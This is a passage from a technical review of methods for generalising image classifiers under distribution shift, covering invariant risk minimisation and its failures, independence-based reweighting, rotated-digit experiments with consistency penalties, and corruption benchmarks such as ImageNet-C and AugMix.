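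They also give a numerical example. An input $x_1$ causes $y$, which in turn causes a second input $x_2$:

$$x_1 = \text{noise}_1,\qquad y = x_1+\text{noise}_2,\qquad x_2 = y+\text{noise}_3.$$

The first two noise terms have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the third has a variance of 1 in both. A regression on both inputs gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $x_1$ alone has a slope of 1 in both. Only this last rule still works if something interferes with $x_2$ in the target. Group worst-case training does not find it, because under technical conditions its solution also minimises some weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimising any such average gives $x_2$ most of the weight. The HSIC-loss would not be zero for this rule either, since the size of the noise varies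 together with the spread of $x_1$.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation $\Phi(x)$ of the input such that one and the same classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, the condition means that the average label for a given value of $\Phi(x)$ is the same in all environments where that value occurs. A representation of the animal's shape meets this condition, but one that includes the background does not.

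Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the exact version hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which treats the whole network as the representation $f$ and multiplies its output by a single number $w$:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e\Big[R_e(f)+\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero if scaling all the outputs up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. For squared error, this happens when the average product of prediction and residual is zero in each environment. This condition is much weaker than independence of residuals and inputs.

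### Why it has little to offer under pure covariate shift

IRM addresses changes in $P(y|x)$. If only $P(x)$ differs between environments, the full input already satisfies the invariance condition, and the constraint has nothing to remove. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that all environments have the same support and that a finite family of models contains the true function. To come within $\nu$ of the best possible loss with probability $1-\delta$, ERM then needs about

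$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of models and $L$ bounds the loss. For a large family, IRM needs the same number with 4 in place of 2. Both methods converge to the true function, and neither has a real advantage in speed. But a family that contains the true function is also the case in which ordinary training is already safe. The theorem leaves open what happens when the family is too limited, where covariate shift does the most damage. Krueger and colleagues expect risk extrapolation to help there and IRM not to.

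When a hidden cause affects both the label and some input features, or when the label causes some of them, ERM remains biased no matter how much data it has. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the best predictor with on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, provided the environments are varied enough. The result extends to polynomials of degree $p$, but the number of environments must then grow like $n^p$ for $n$ input features.

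They tested this on MNIST digits coloured red or green, which had to be classified as 0–4 or 5–9. Colour matched the label in about 90% and 80% of the images in two training environments, but in only 10% at test time. In one version, they created the link between colour and label by discarding most images whose colour did not match, which leaves $P(y|x)$ unchanged. IRM and ERM performed about equally well in that version with 1,000 to 60,000 examples. IRM was better in three versions where $P(y|x)$ changed, but when a hidden cause produced the link, IRM's error rate was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

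### Failures of invariant risk minimisation

IRM needs many environments even for the changes in $P(y|x)$ that it addresses. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses data with some features whose relation to the label is fixed and $d_e$ unstable features whose relation to it varies. If everything is linear, exact IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, it generally selects a predictor that relies on the unstable features.

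For example, suppose two unstable features each have a variance of 1. Their averages for the positive class are (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with opposite signs for the negative class. The sum of the features averages 3 for the positive class in both environments, so it looks invariant. It also helps predict the label, so IRM keeps it. In a target environment where the positive class has averages of (−2, −1), the sum predicts the wrong class. A third training environment with averages of (3, 1) would have exposed the problem, because the sum averages 4 there. Each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy. An image may have many unstable features, so ruling out every misleading combination may take many environments.

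For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training environments and all the features everywhere else. Its penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$, so the penalty would hardly favor the right solution over it. The predictor behaves like ERM in a sufficiently different environment, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the unstable correlations are reversed there. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. Still, the same difficulty arises with inputs outside the source support, where the training loss does not determine the network's behavior. The results extend to penalties on the variance of the losses.

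The practical version of IRM has a further weakness. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two binary inputs, shape and colour. IRM works as intended when shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. It ignores colour, so its loss stays the same when the colours are reversed at test time, while ERM is wrong in 90% of cases.

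They then changed the numbers so that shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. The table shows the squared-error losses, including those for IRM restricted to scaling, the form on which IRMv1 is based.

| | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Test: colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
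| IRM with scaling only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The restricted form relies on colour even more than ERM does. Its condition rules out some predictors, but the invariant predictor is not the best of those that remain. Kamath and colleagues show that even infinitely many training environments may not solve this problem, and that IRMv1 has it too. In this example, all three predictors still choose the same class for every input, so the failure affects their confidence but not their error rate.

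### Reweighting until the features are independent

Independence-driven reweighting also tries to remove reliance on features like the background, but it assumes covariate shift and needs no environment labels. Suppose a source contains 450 images of cows on grass, 50 of cows on sand, 50 of camels on grass and 450 of camels on sand. Weighting each image in the common combinations by 0.56 and each image in the rare ones by 5 gives all four combinations about the same total weight. The background then carries no information about the animal in the weighted data, so using it does not improve predictions. Unlike importance weighting, this method needs no target inputs, because it aims to make features independent rather than to match a particular target.

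Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, applied the idea to neural networks in a method called StableNet. The method needs no labels for which features represent shape and which represent background. StableNet learns a weight for each training image so that the features the network computes depend less on one another, and trains the network on the weighted loss. To detect non-linear dependence, it applies random cosine functions to the features and measures the covariances between the results.

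The theoretical analysis by Xu and colleagues treats such methods as feature selection. They define a minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of features that predicts the label as well as all the features together. For common losses, they prove that this set is sufficient for the best possible prediction under any covariate shift that keeps the same support, and that under ideal conditions the reweighting can identify it. The main step is short. If $g(x_S)$ is the expected label and depends only on the features in the set $S$, and the weights $w$ make all features independent, then for any feature $x_j$ outside $S$,

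$$\mathrm{Cov}_w(x_j, y)=\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(x_j,\,g(x_S)\big)=0.$$

A weighted linear regression therefore gives $x_j$ a coefficient of zero, even if the true function $g$ is not linear. But a variable that determines the label can also get a coefficient of zero, as $x_1$ does when $y=x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero.

The ideal case requires every combination of feature values to occur in the source, since reweighting cannot add images of cows on sand if there are none. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. In the example, it is 360 for the 1,000 images, and it shrinks quickly as the number of features grows and rare combinations become rarer. In a deep network, the features change during training, so the theorem about a fixed list of variables applies only loosely to StableNet.

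*Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead selects features using worst-case training. The developer specifies a set of possible input distributions, and the method uses worst-case bounds to identify features that are safe to discard, with guarantees for finite samples. These guarantees hold within that set, so the developer again has to decide in advance how far the inputs might shift.

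## Controlled experiments on rotated images

Rotation is convenient for testing these methods because an experimenter can set the angle exactly without changing anything else in the image. The experiments in this section differ mostly in which angles the training data contain. In some, every training image is upright, so rotation is an unknown shift. Others train on some angles and test on different ones. The easiest train on rotated copies that cover all the test angles.

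### Training on upright images only

In their digit test, Greenfeld and Shalit compared the HSIC-loss with cross-entropy on three kinds of network, one convolutional and two fully connected. The fully connected networks had either two or four hidden layers, with several widths between 256 and 1,024 units. They ran each experiment 20 times, training on 10,000 randomly chosen upright digits for seven passes through the data. On digits rotated by up to 45 degrees, the HSIC-loss did better than cross-entropy for all three architectures.

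This agreement makes a chance result unlikely. The size of the advantage is harder to state because the paper plots medians and quartiles without listing the values. Greenfeld and Shalit used the same number of training steps for both losses to make the comparison fair, but this does not guarantee that both had converged.

The paper gives the kernel parameter for images as $\gamma = 22$, following a rule from Mooij and colleagues. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the average squared distance between two MNIST digits is about 100, so in the formula $\exp(-\gamma d^2)$ this value would give any two different digits a similarity of almost zero. The HSIC-loss would then not depend on which inputs resemble each other and would only favor residuals with little spread. Presumably 22 is instead a width that divides the distance, which matters to anyone repeating the test.

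Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on upright images and tested it on images rotated randomly by up to 20 degrees in either direction. With cross-entropy, accuracy fell by 17.2 points, and the last column gives the share of this drop that each alternative recovered.

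| Training loss | Upright | Rotated | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.90% | 73.73% | |
| HSIC-loss | 91.03% | 76.56% | 16% |
| Error entropy | 91.10% | 75.48% | 10% |
| Mutual information | 91.17% | 76.79% | 18% |

The HSIC-loss recovers about a sixth of the accuracy lost to rotation without reducing accuracy on upright images. But the network still misclassifies nearly one in four rotated images, compared with one in eleven upright ones. Half of the rotated test images are tilted by less than 10 degrees, so accuracy near 20 degrees is probably well below the average for rotated images.

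The formula for the error-entropy loss does not include the inputs, yet this loss produced an improvement of 1.75 points, compared with 2.83 for the HSIC-loss. More than half of the HSIC-loss's gain may therefore come from replacing cross-entropy with a loss on the residuals, whether or not that loss measures their dependence on the image. However, minimising error entropy in its exact form also minimises the mutual information between residual and input, so the error-entropy gain could also come from reducing that dependence. A network trained with squared error would help to separate these explanations, but neither paper includes one in its rotation test.

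It is also unclear how reliable the differences are. Yu and colleagues attach an uncertainty to each accuracy, for example 90.90 ± 0.002 for cross-entropy on upright images and 73.73 ± 0.086 on rotated ones. These uncertainties can hardly be percentage points, because 0.002 points is a fifth of one image in a test set of 10,000, and separately trained networks normally differ by much more than that. If they are fractions, ± 0.086 means 8.6 points, and the ± 0.034 for the HSIC-loss on rotated images means 3.4 points. Both are larger than the gain of 2.8 points. Whether the gain could be chance would then depend on the number of runs, which the paper does not state for this table. The 20 runs by Greenfeld and Shalit are better evidence that the HSIC-loss helps, although the figures from Yu and colleagues are a better guide to the size of the improvement.

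Neither test includes a network trained on rotated copies. The omission is understandable because both papers are about shifts that nobody anticipated, but it means the tests don't measure how far the HSIC-loss falls short of augmentation when the developer does anticipate the rotation. The gap is probably large. In an experiment described below, on digits at five angles up to 45 degrees, a plain network reached 97.4% on the angles it had trained on. If augmentation works about as well for clothing, it would recover most of the 17 points. The tests also leave out augmentation unrelated to rotation, such as small shifts or added noise. That would be a fairer comparison for the HSIC-loss, because a developer could use it without expecting any particular change.

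### Training on some of the angles

Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance*, trained a model on MNIST digits rotated by 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by ±55 and ±65 degrees. Their method does not require angle labels. An encoder turns each image into two sets of features, here called class features and leftover features. A classifier uses only the class features. A decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the leftover features and a noisy version of the class features. The noise makes the class features unreliable, so the decoder does best when the leftover features contain the angle and other details irrelevant to the label. Two more networks learn to predict each set of features from the other, and the encoder is trained to make them fail, which discourages it from storing the same information in both sets.

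The table compares this method with three others trained on the same rotated digits. The first is a plain network, which uses augmentation alone. The second has the decoder but not the two opposing networks. The third, an earlier method called controllable adversarial invariance, uses the angle of each training image as an extra label.

| Method | Training angles | ±55° | ±65° |
|---|---|---|---|
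| Augmentation alone | 97.4% | 82.6% | 67.4% |
| With decoder only | 97.2% | 82.9% | 68.2% |
| Full method | 97.7% | 85.6% | 69.6% |
| Earlier method with angle labels | 95.8% | 82.6% | 66.2% |

At ten degrees beyond the last training angle, the plain network loses 14.8 points of accuracy, and the full method recovers 3.0 of them, about a fifth. At twenty degrees beyond, the plain network loses 30.0 points and the full method recovers 2.2, less than a tenth. The paper reports single values with no measure of the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

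Jaiswal and colleagues also measured how much the features still depended on the angle by trying to predict the angle from them. The predictions were right 59% of the time for the plain network and 34% for the full method, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five angles. The full method therefore removed much of the information about the training angles, but this improved accuracy at new angles by only two or three points. Features that hardly vary between −45 and 45 degrees can still change at 65, because training did not constrain them there.

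(The paper describes the rotations as being "about the Y-axis". Taken literally, this would make a digit narrower, and with a simple projection −45 and 45 degrees would look identical. A predictor could then identify the angle at most 60% of the time. From the leftover features it succeeded 77% of the time, so ordinary rotation in the plane of the image is the likelier meaning.)

The same networks were also tested on digits with thinner or thicker strokes, a change unrelated to rotation. On the thickest strokes, accuracy was 53.4% for the plain network, 60.6% for the full method and 51.9% for the method with angle labels. The full method beat the plain network at all four stroke widths, by between 0.8 and 7.2 points, while the method with angle labels was worse than the plain network at all four. Using angle labels therefore gave no protection against changes in stroke width and may have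 done some harm. Because every network was trained on rotated digits, the test cannot show whether training on rotated digits helped or hurt accuracy when stroke width changed.

A consistency penalty did more than this in an experiment by Huang and colleagues. They used DAIR-SQ, which pushes the losses on an image and its copy towards each other. In the version reported with exact figures, the original digits were rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, and the copies by random angles between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees or between 202.5 and 247.5 degrees. The test digits were upright, 22.5 degrees from the nearest training angle. The network had three convolutional layers and was trained on 20,000 examples. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly classified upright digits that the network also classified correctly upside down.

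| Training | Upright digits | Still correct upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 16.9% | 64.1% |
| Originals and copies | 72.0% | 88.3% |
| Originals and copies with DAIR-SQ | 86.6% | 95.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the copies, even though they do not include the test angle. The penalty adds another 14.6 points, far more than the reported spreads of 1.7 and 0.6 points. Without copies, the network recognised 86% of the 0s, which look much the same at any angle, but less than 1% of the 1s, 3s and 6s. With the copies alone, it recognised 51% of the 4s, and adding the penalty raised this to 80%.

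The size of this gain depends on the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, and on the length of training.

| $\lambda$ | After 40 epochs | After 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| 8.85 | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| 16.23 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| 100 | 47.0% | 69.4% |

At $\lambda = 100$ the network did worse than with augmentation alone, even after the longer training. Huang and colleagues explain that a strong penalty slows convergence, which fits the large improvement between 40 and 160 epochs (passes through the training data). They chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on validation data. If those images had the same angles as the test images, a developer facing an unknown shift could not choose $\lambda$ this way and would risk setting the penalty too high.

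The main text of the paper describes the test differently, with copies at 0 to 30 degrees and test digits at any angle. Among the penalties compared there, only DAIR-SQ and the KL penalty on output probabilities improved on augmentation. The others ended at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, when $\lambda$ was large. Huang and colleagues also replaced some training labels with random ones, and DAIR-SQ was more robust than the KL penalty as the number of wrong labels grew. This is plausibly because the network tends to have a high loss on wrongly labelled digits, and the DAIR-SQ penalty is weak where losses are high.

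A further test used rotated copies of only some of the digits. With the penalty, copying 20% to 30% of the digits gave about the same accuracy as copying all of them. Copying just 10% with the penalty gave higher accuracy than copying every digit without it. So the penalty can make up for missing copies as well as missing angles.

### Copies that cover the test angles

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen varied the number of rotated copies in a setting where the developer knows the range of angles. They rotated both the copies and the test digits by random angles between 35 and 70 degrees. The training sets contained 10,000 originals with 100 to 5,000 copies, or 1,000 originals with 100 to 1,000 copies. The network had two convolutional layers, and they trained it five times on each data set. They compared ordinary training on all the images with CoRe, which penalises differences between the network's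 predictions for a digit and its copy.

In the highlighted example, CoRe lowered the error rate on rotated digits to 10%. The caption reports "22% accuracy" for the standard network, but this is almost certainly a mistake for a 22% error rate, because the detailed results are all error rates and a 78% error rate would be surprising for a network trained on digits rotated within the test range. If so, the penalty removed more than half of the errors. CoRe had the lower error rate on rotated digits for every number of copies tested. With 1,000 originals, it also lowered the error rate on upright digits.

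CoRe achieved this with an average of only about 1.2 pairs per batch, since each batch had 120 images and the training set contained 100 copies and 10,000 originals. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen mention that some batches contain no pairs, which makes the optimisation harder.

The advantage disappears when copies are plentiful. In another test by Huang and colleagues, the originals were upright, and the program rotated each copy during training by a new random angle from the full circle, which included the test angles. Augmentation alone performed very well, and none of the penalties improved on it. Huang and colleagues suspect that this holds generally when the augmentation suits the test.

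If a network already classifies both an upright 7 and its rotated copies correctly and with high confidence, both losses are close to zero. A penalty on the difference between them is then also close to zero, and there is nothing left for it to correct. With few copies, or a target outside their range, the network still treats some rotated digits differently, and a penalty can help. A penalty also helped in the contrast experiment by Wang and colleagues, where the copies covered the test but augmentation alone had failed to find a good solution.

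### When turning a digit changes its label

In the 6-and-9 test by Huang and colleagues, the original digits were upright and the test digits were rotated by 0 to 60 degrees. The upside-down copies had correctly swapped labels but did not match the test digits.

Training on these copies lowered accuracy on upright digits and on most tilted ones. At 45 degrees, a weak KL penalty did slightly better than augmentation but did not beat ordinary training on the originals. Stronger KL penalties did worse, as one would expect, since the penalty ignores the swapped labels. Only DAIR-SQ beat ordinary training at 45 degrees, and only DAIR-SQ did so consistently at the larger angles.

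Huang and colleagues attribute the harm to the new test angles, but these were just as new to the network trained without copies. A more specific reason may be the swapped labels. The experiment by Benton and colleagues showed that handwritten 6s and 9s differ in more than orientation. Many people, for example, write the tail of a 9 as a straight line. In the training set with copies, however, every shape occurs once as a 6 and once as a 9, so only orientation predicts the label. The network therefore can't use differences in shape, which would still be present in a tilted image, and must rely on orientation, which tilting changes.

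It is less clear why DAIR-SQ helps. Equal losses may put a digit and its upside-down copy equally far from the decision boundary. The network's answer would then tend to change about halfway between them, near 90 degrees, so a tilt of 45 or 60 degrees would not cross the boundary. Augmentation alone does not make these distances equal, so the answer could change at a much smaller tilt for one of the two images. Huang and colleagues prove that DAIR-SQ can outperform augmentation with unlimited data, but their proof is for a linear regression problem in which the copies alter only a misleading feature.

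The case is unusual, because most augmentation keeps the label and would not remove the differences in shape.

### The results side by side

In the table, "baseline" means ordinary training on upright images for the tests by Greenfeld and Shalit and by Yu and colleagues. For all the other tests, it means augmentation without a penalty. Where a paper gives no exact figure, the table shows the direction of the result.

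| Test | Training angles | Test angles | Runs | Baseline | With the other loss or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfeld and Shalit, digits | 0° | −45° to 45° | 20 | Large drop | HSIC-loss: higher for all architectures |
| Yu and colleagues, clothing | 0° | −20° to 20° | Not stated | 73.7% | HSIC-loss: 76.6%; mutual information: 76.8% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues, digits | 0°, ±22.5°, ±45° | ±55° | Not stated | 82.6% | Full method: 85.6% |
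| Jaiswal and colleagues, digits | 0°, ±22.5°, ±45° | ±65° | Not stated | 67.4% | Full method: 69.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, digits | 90°, 270°; copies at 22.5–67.5° and 202.5–247.5° | 0° | 3 or 10 | 72.0% | DAIR-SQ: 86.6% |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, digits | 0°; few copies at 35–70° | 35° to 70° | 5 | 78% | CoRe: 90% |
| Huang and colleagues, digits | 0°; copies at any angle | Within the range of the copies | 3 or 10 | Very good | No penalty improves on it |
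| Huang and colleagues, 6s and 9s | 0°; copies at 180° with swapped labels | 0° to 60° | Not stated | Generally below training without copies | DAIR-SQ: above training without copies at large angles |

(For their tests on all ten digits, Huang and colleagues mention three runs in the main text and ten in the appendix.)

Comparisons within a row are much safer than comparisons between rows. DAIR-SQ gained 14.6 points over its baseline and the HSIC-loss gained 2.8, but the two tests differed too much to show which loss is better for an unknown shift. DAIR-SQ had pairs of training images that differed only in their angle, while the HSIC-loss had no rotated images in training. With only upright digits and no rotated copies, DAIR-SQ would have no pairs to compare and would reduce to ordinary training. The two tests also used different pictures and networks.

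Results at different angles are not directly comparable either. A test that rotates every image by 65 degrees contains only hard images, while one that picks random angles between −45 and 45 degrees includes many that are nearly upright. Average accuracy over the whole range can therefore be higher than accuracy at a single large angle, even if the network is no better at handling rotation. Accuracy on clothing images fell 17 points within 20 degrees, so a 20-degree limit on clothing is not necessarily an easier test than a 45-degree limit on digits.

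None of the five papers uses the same network and the same upright training digits to compare cross-entropy, the HSIC-loss, unrelated augmentation such as noise, and rotation over both correct and incorrect ranges. A developer would most want this comparison, because separate accuracies at each test angle would show how wrong the guessed range has to be before the HSIC-loss becomes the better choice.

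## Image-corruption benchmarks: does augmentation help against corruptions it did not imitate?

Lenses, weather and file formats alter photographs in so many ways that a developer can rarely list them all. Image-corruption benchmarks therefore test a classifier on many kinds of damage. Researchers are expected to keep the test corruptions out of the training data, so that each one is an unknown shift.

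### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 simulated corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
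| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph appears in 75 versions. CIFAR-10-C is a smaller benchmark that applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates $E_{s,c}$ on corruption $c$ over the severities $s$, and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

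$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scored 76.7%, meaning it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Most of this improvement came from higher overall accuracy, since ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

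"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations", which introduced ImageNet-C, discourages training on the test corruptions and asks researchers to say so if they do. It allows training on other distortions, including uniform noise, even though the test includes Gaussian noise. The rule therefore covers the test corruptions themselves but not similar ones. How much this matters depends on how much training on one distortion helps with another.

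### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Early results suggested that augmentation hardly helps against corruptions it did not imitate. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes, such as dog and chair, and trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted images. A network trained on a single distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a large margin. On other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than a network trained on clean photographs and sometimes worse. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

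Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight distortions, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. These networks were highly accurate on all eight, but reached only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise reached over 70%. The images with uniform noise were also grey and low in contrast, but training had included grey images and low-contrast images, so the noise itself probably caused the low accuracy.

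They concluded that augmentation with distortions may not be enough, because nobody can train on every possible distortion. The experiment is good evidence against adding a few fixed distortions one at a time, but it did not test augmentation that combines many random operations in the same image.

### Why noise training helps with blur and hurts with fog

Training on one distortion can also make a network worse at others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explained part of this pattern with spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies forming gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies forming fine detail and grain. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so a larger share of it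 is in the high ones. Many kinds of blur also affect mainly the high frequencies, whereas fog and changes in contrast affect mainly the low ones.

Yin and colleagues compared four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses small pixel changes chosen to raise the network's loss. AutoAugment uses a mixture of image operations that a search program selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, contains them. The table shows accuracy on some of the benchmark's corruptions.

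| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation | Average of all corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| AutoAugment | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% | 71% | 86% |

Noise training raised average accuracy by six points but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The choice of score can hide or exaggerate such a trade-off. When mean corruption error is calculated with the standard network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, noise training scores 98%, barely better than the standard network's 100%. This score gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the standard network already handled well. On fog, for example, the error rate rose from 10% to 28%, which counts as 2.8 times the baseline.

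Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding wave patterns, each of a single frequency, to the test images. The standard network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made the network much more robust to high frequencies and somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. This suggests that the noise-trained network had learned to ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes across the image, which fog and low contrast disturb.

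Matching a corruption's frequencies does not guarantee that an augmentation will help against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same typical strength at each frequency as fog, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, where photographs carry most of their information.

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, and Yin and colleagues took this as a reason to use more varied augmentation. But they thought augmentation alone was unlikely to be a complete solution and called for new architectures or loss functions to go with it.

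### AugMix: how much comes from the images and how much from the loss

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) combined varied augmentation with an invariance loss. The method applies three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating or shifting the image, to each photograph. It averages the three results with random weights, then averages that mixture with the original photograph. A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, and the averaging keeps the copy closer to the original. The loss includes a consistency penalty, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the network assigns the same probabilities to the original and two of these augmented copies.

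To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues augmented images without noise, blur or operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. They also measured the parts of the method separately. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
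| One random chain with consistency penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains with consistency penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the mixed images. On CIFAR-10-C, they account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points, and the penalty adds 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, the images account for 13.5 points and the penalty for 3.9. The penalty's share may not be due to consistency alone, because computing it requires the network to process three versions of each photograph at every step. More mixing is not always better. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with Mixup, which blends pairs of different photographs, the error rate on CIFAR-10-C rose to 13.3%.

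On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error of ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4%. It improved the score for all 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast, and slightly lowered the error rate on clean images. (The starting value of 80.6% is about four points higher than the one that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported for the same architecture and the same clean error rate, so small differences between papers mean little.)

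The corruption error on motion blur fell from 84% to 66%, one of the largest improvements, although AugMix contains no blur operation. This could mean that varied training makes a network robust in general, or that AugMix's operations produce something like motion blur.

### Measuring how closely an augmentation resembles a corruption

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid, altered copies of each image, using one type of operation per network, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations helped a lot, but colour operations did not help. Overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph makes it look as if the camera moved. Training images can therefore resemble a test corruption even when that exact corruption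 is excluded from training.

To study this more generally, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure of resemblance. They took a network trained with only default augmentation and used its last hidden layer to turn each image $x$ into a list of features $\hat f(x)$. The effect of an image transformation $t$ is the average change in these features:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

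Two transformations are similar if they move the features in a similar way, even if their programs have nothing in common. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations from the scheme and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance.

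Minimal distance is measured from the corruption to the closest transformation an augmentation scheme produces, instead of to the scheme's average. Suppose the features consist of one number, the corruption is at 0, and a scheme produces transformations at 3 in 99% of cases and at 0.2 in the remaining 1%. The scheme's average is 2.97, but its minimal distance is 0.2. The minimal distance is the better predictor of performance on the corruption if a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues tested whether networks can do so by training on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The error rate on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero.

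For their main experiment, Mintun and colleagues took the nine operations in AugMix, five geometric and four that change colours, and trained a network with each of the $2^9=512$ possible subsets as its augmentation scheme. They then compared each network's error rate on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with its scheme's distance to that corruption. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions (values are in the paper's supplement). It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86), and weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

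These correlations could have another cause. A scheme with more operations is more likely to resemble any given corruption, and it may also make a network more robust for unrelated reasons. Resemblance is still the more likely explanation, partly because single operations had specific effects. Solarise, an operation that creates bright pixels, brought schemes closer to impulse noise but not to motion blur, and sideways shifts did the opposite.

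The second result comes from an experiment in the supplement that held the number of transformations fixed. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix transformations, sorted them by their distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets without the consistency penalty. About 1,000 randomly chosen transformations worked as well as ordinary AugMix training, which uses around five million. About 100 of the closest transformations were enough to beat ordinary AugMix by roughly one percentage point, while choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around five points. The chosen transformations all came from the same scheme, so a difference in the number of operations cannot explain this gap.

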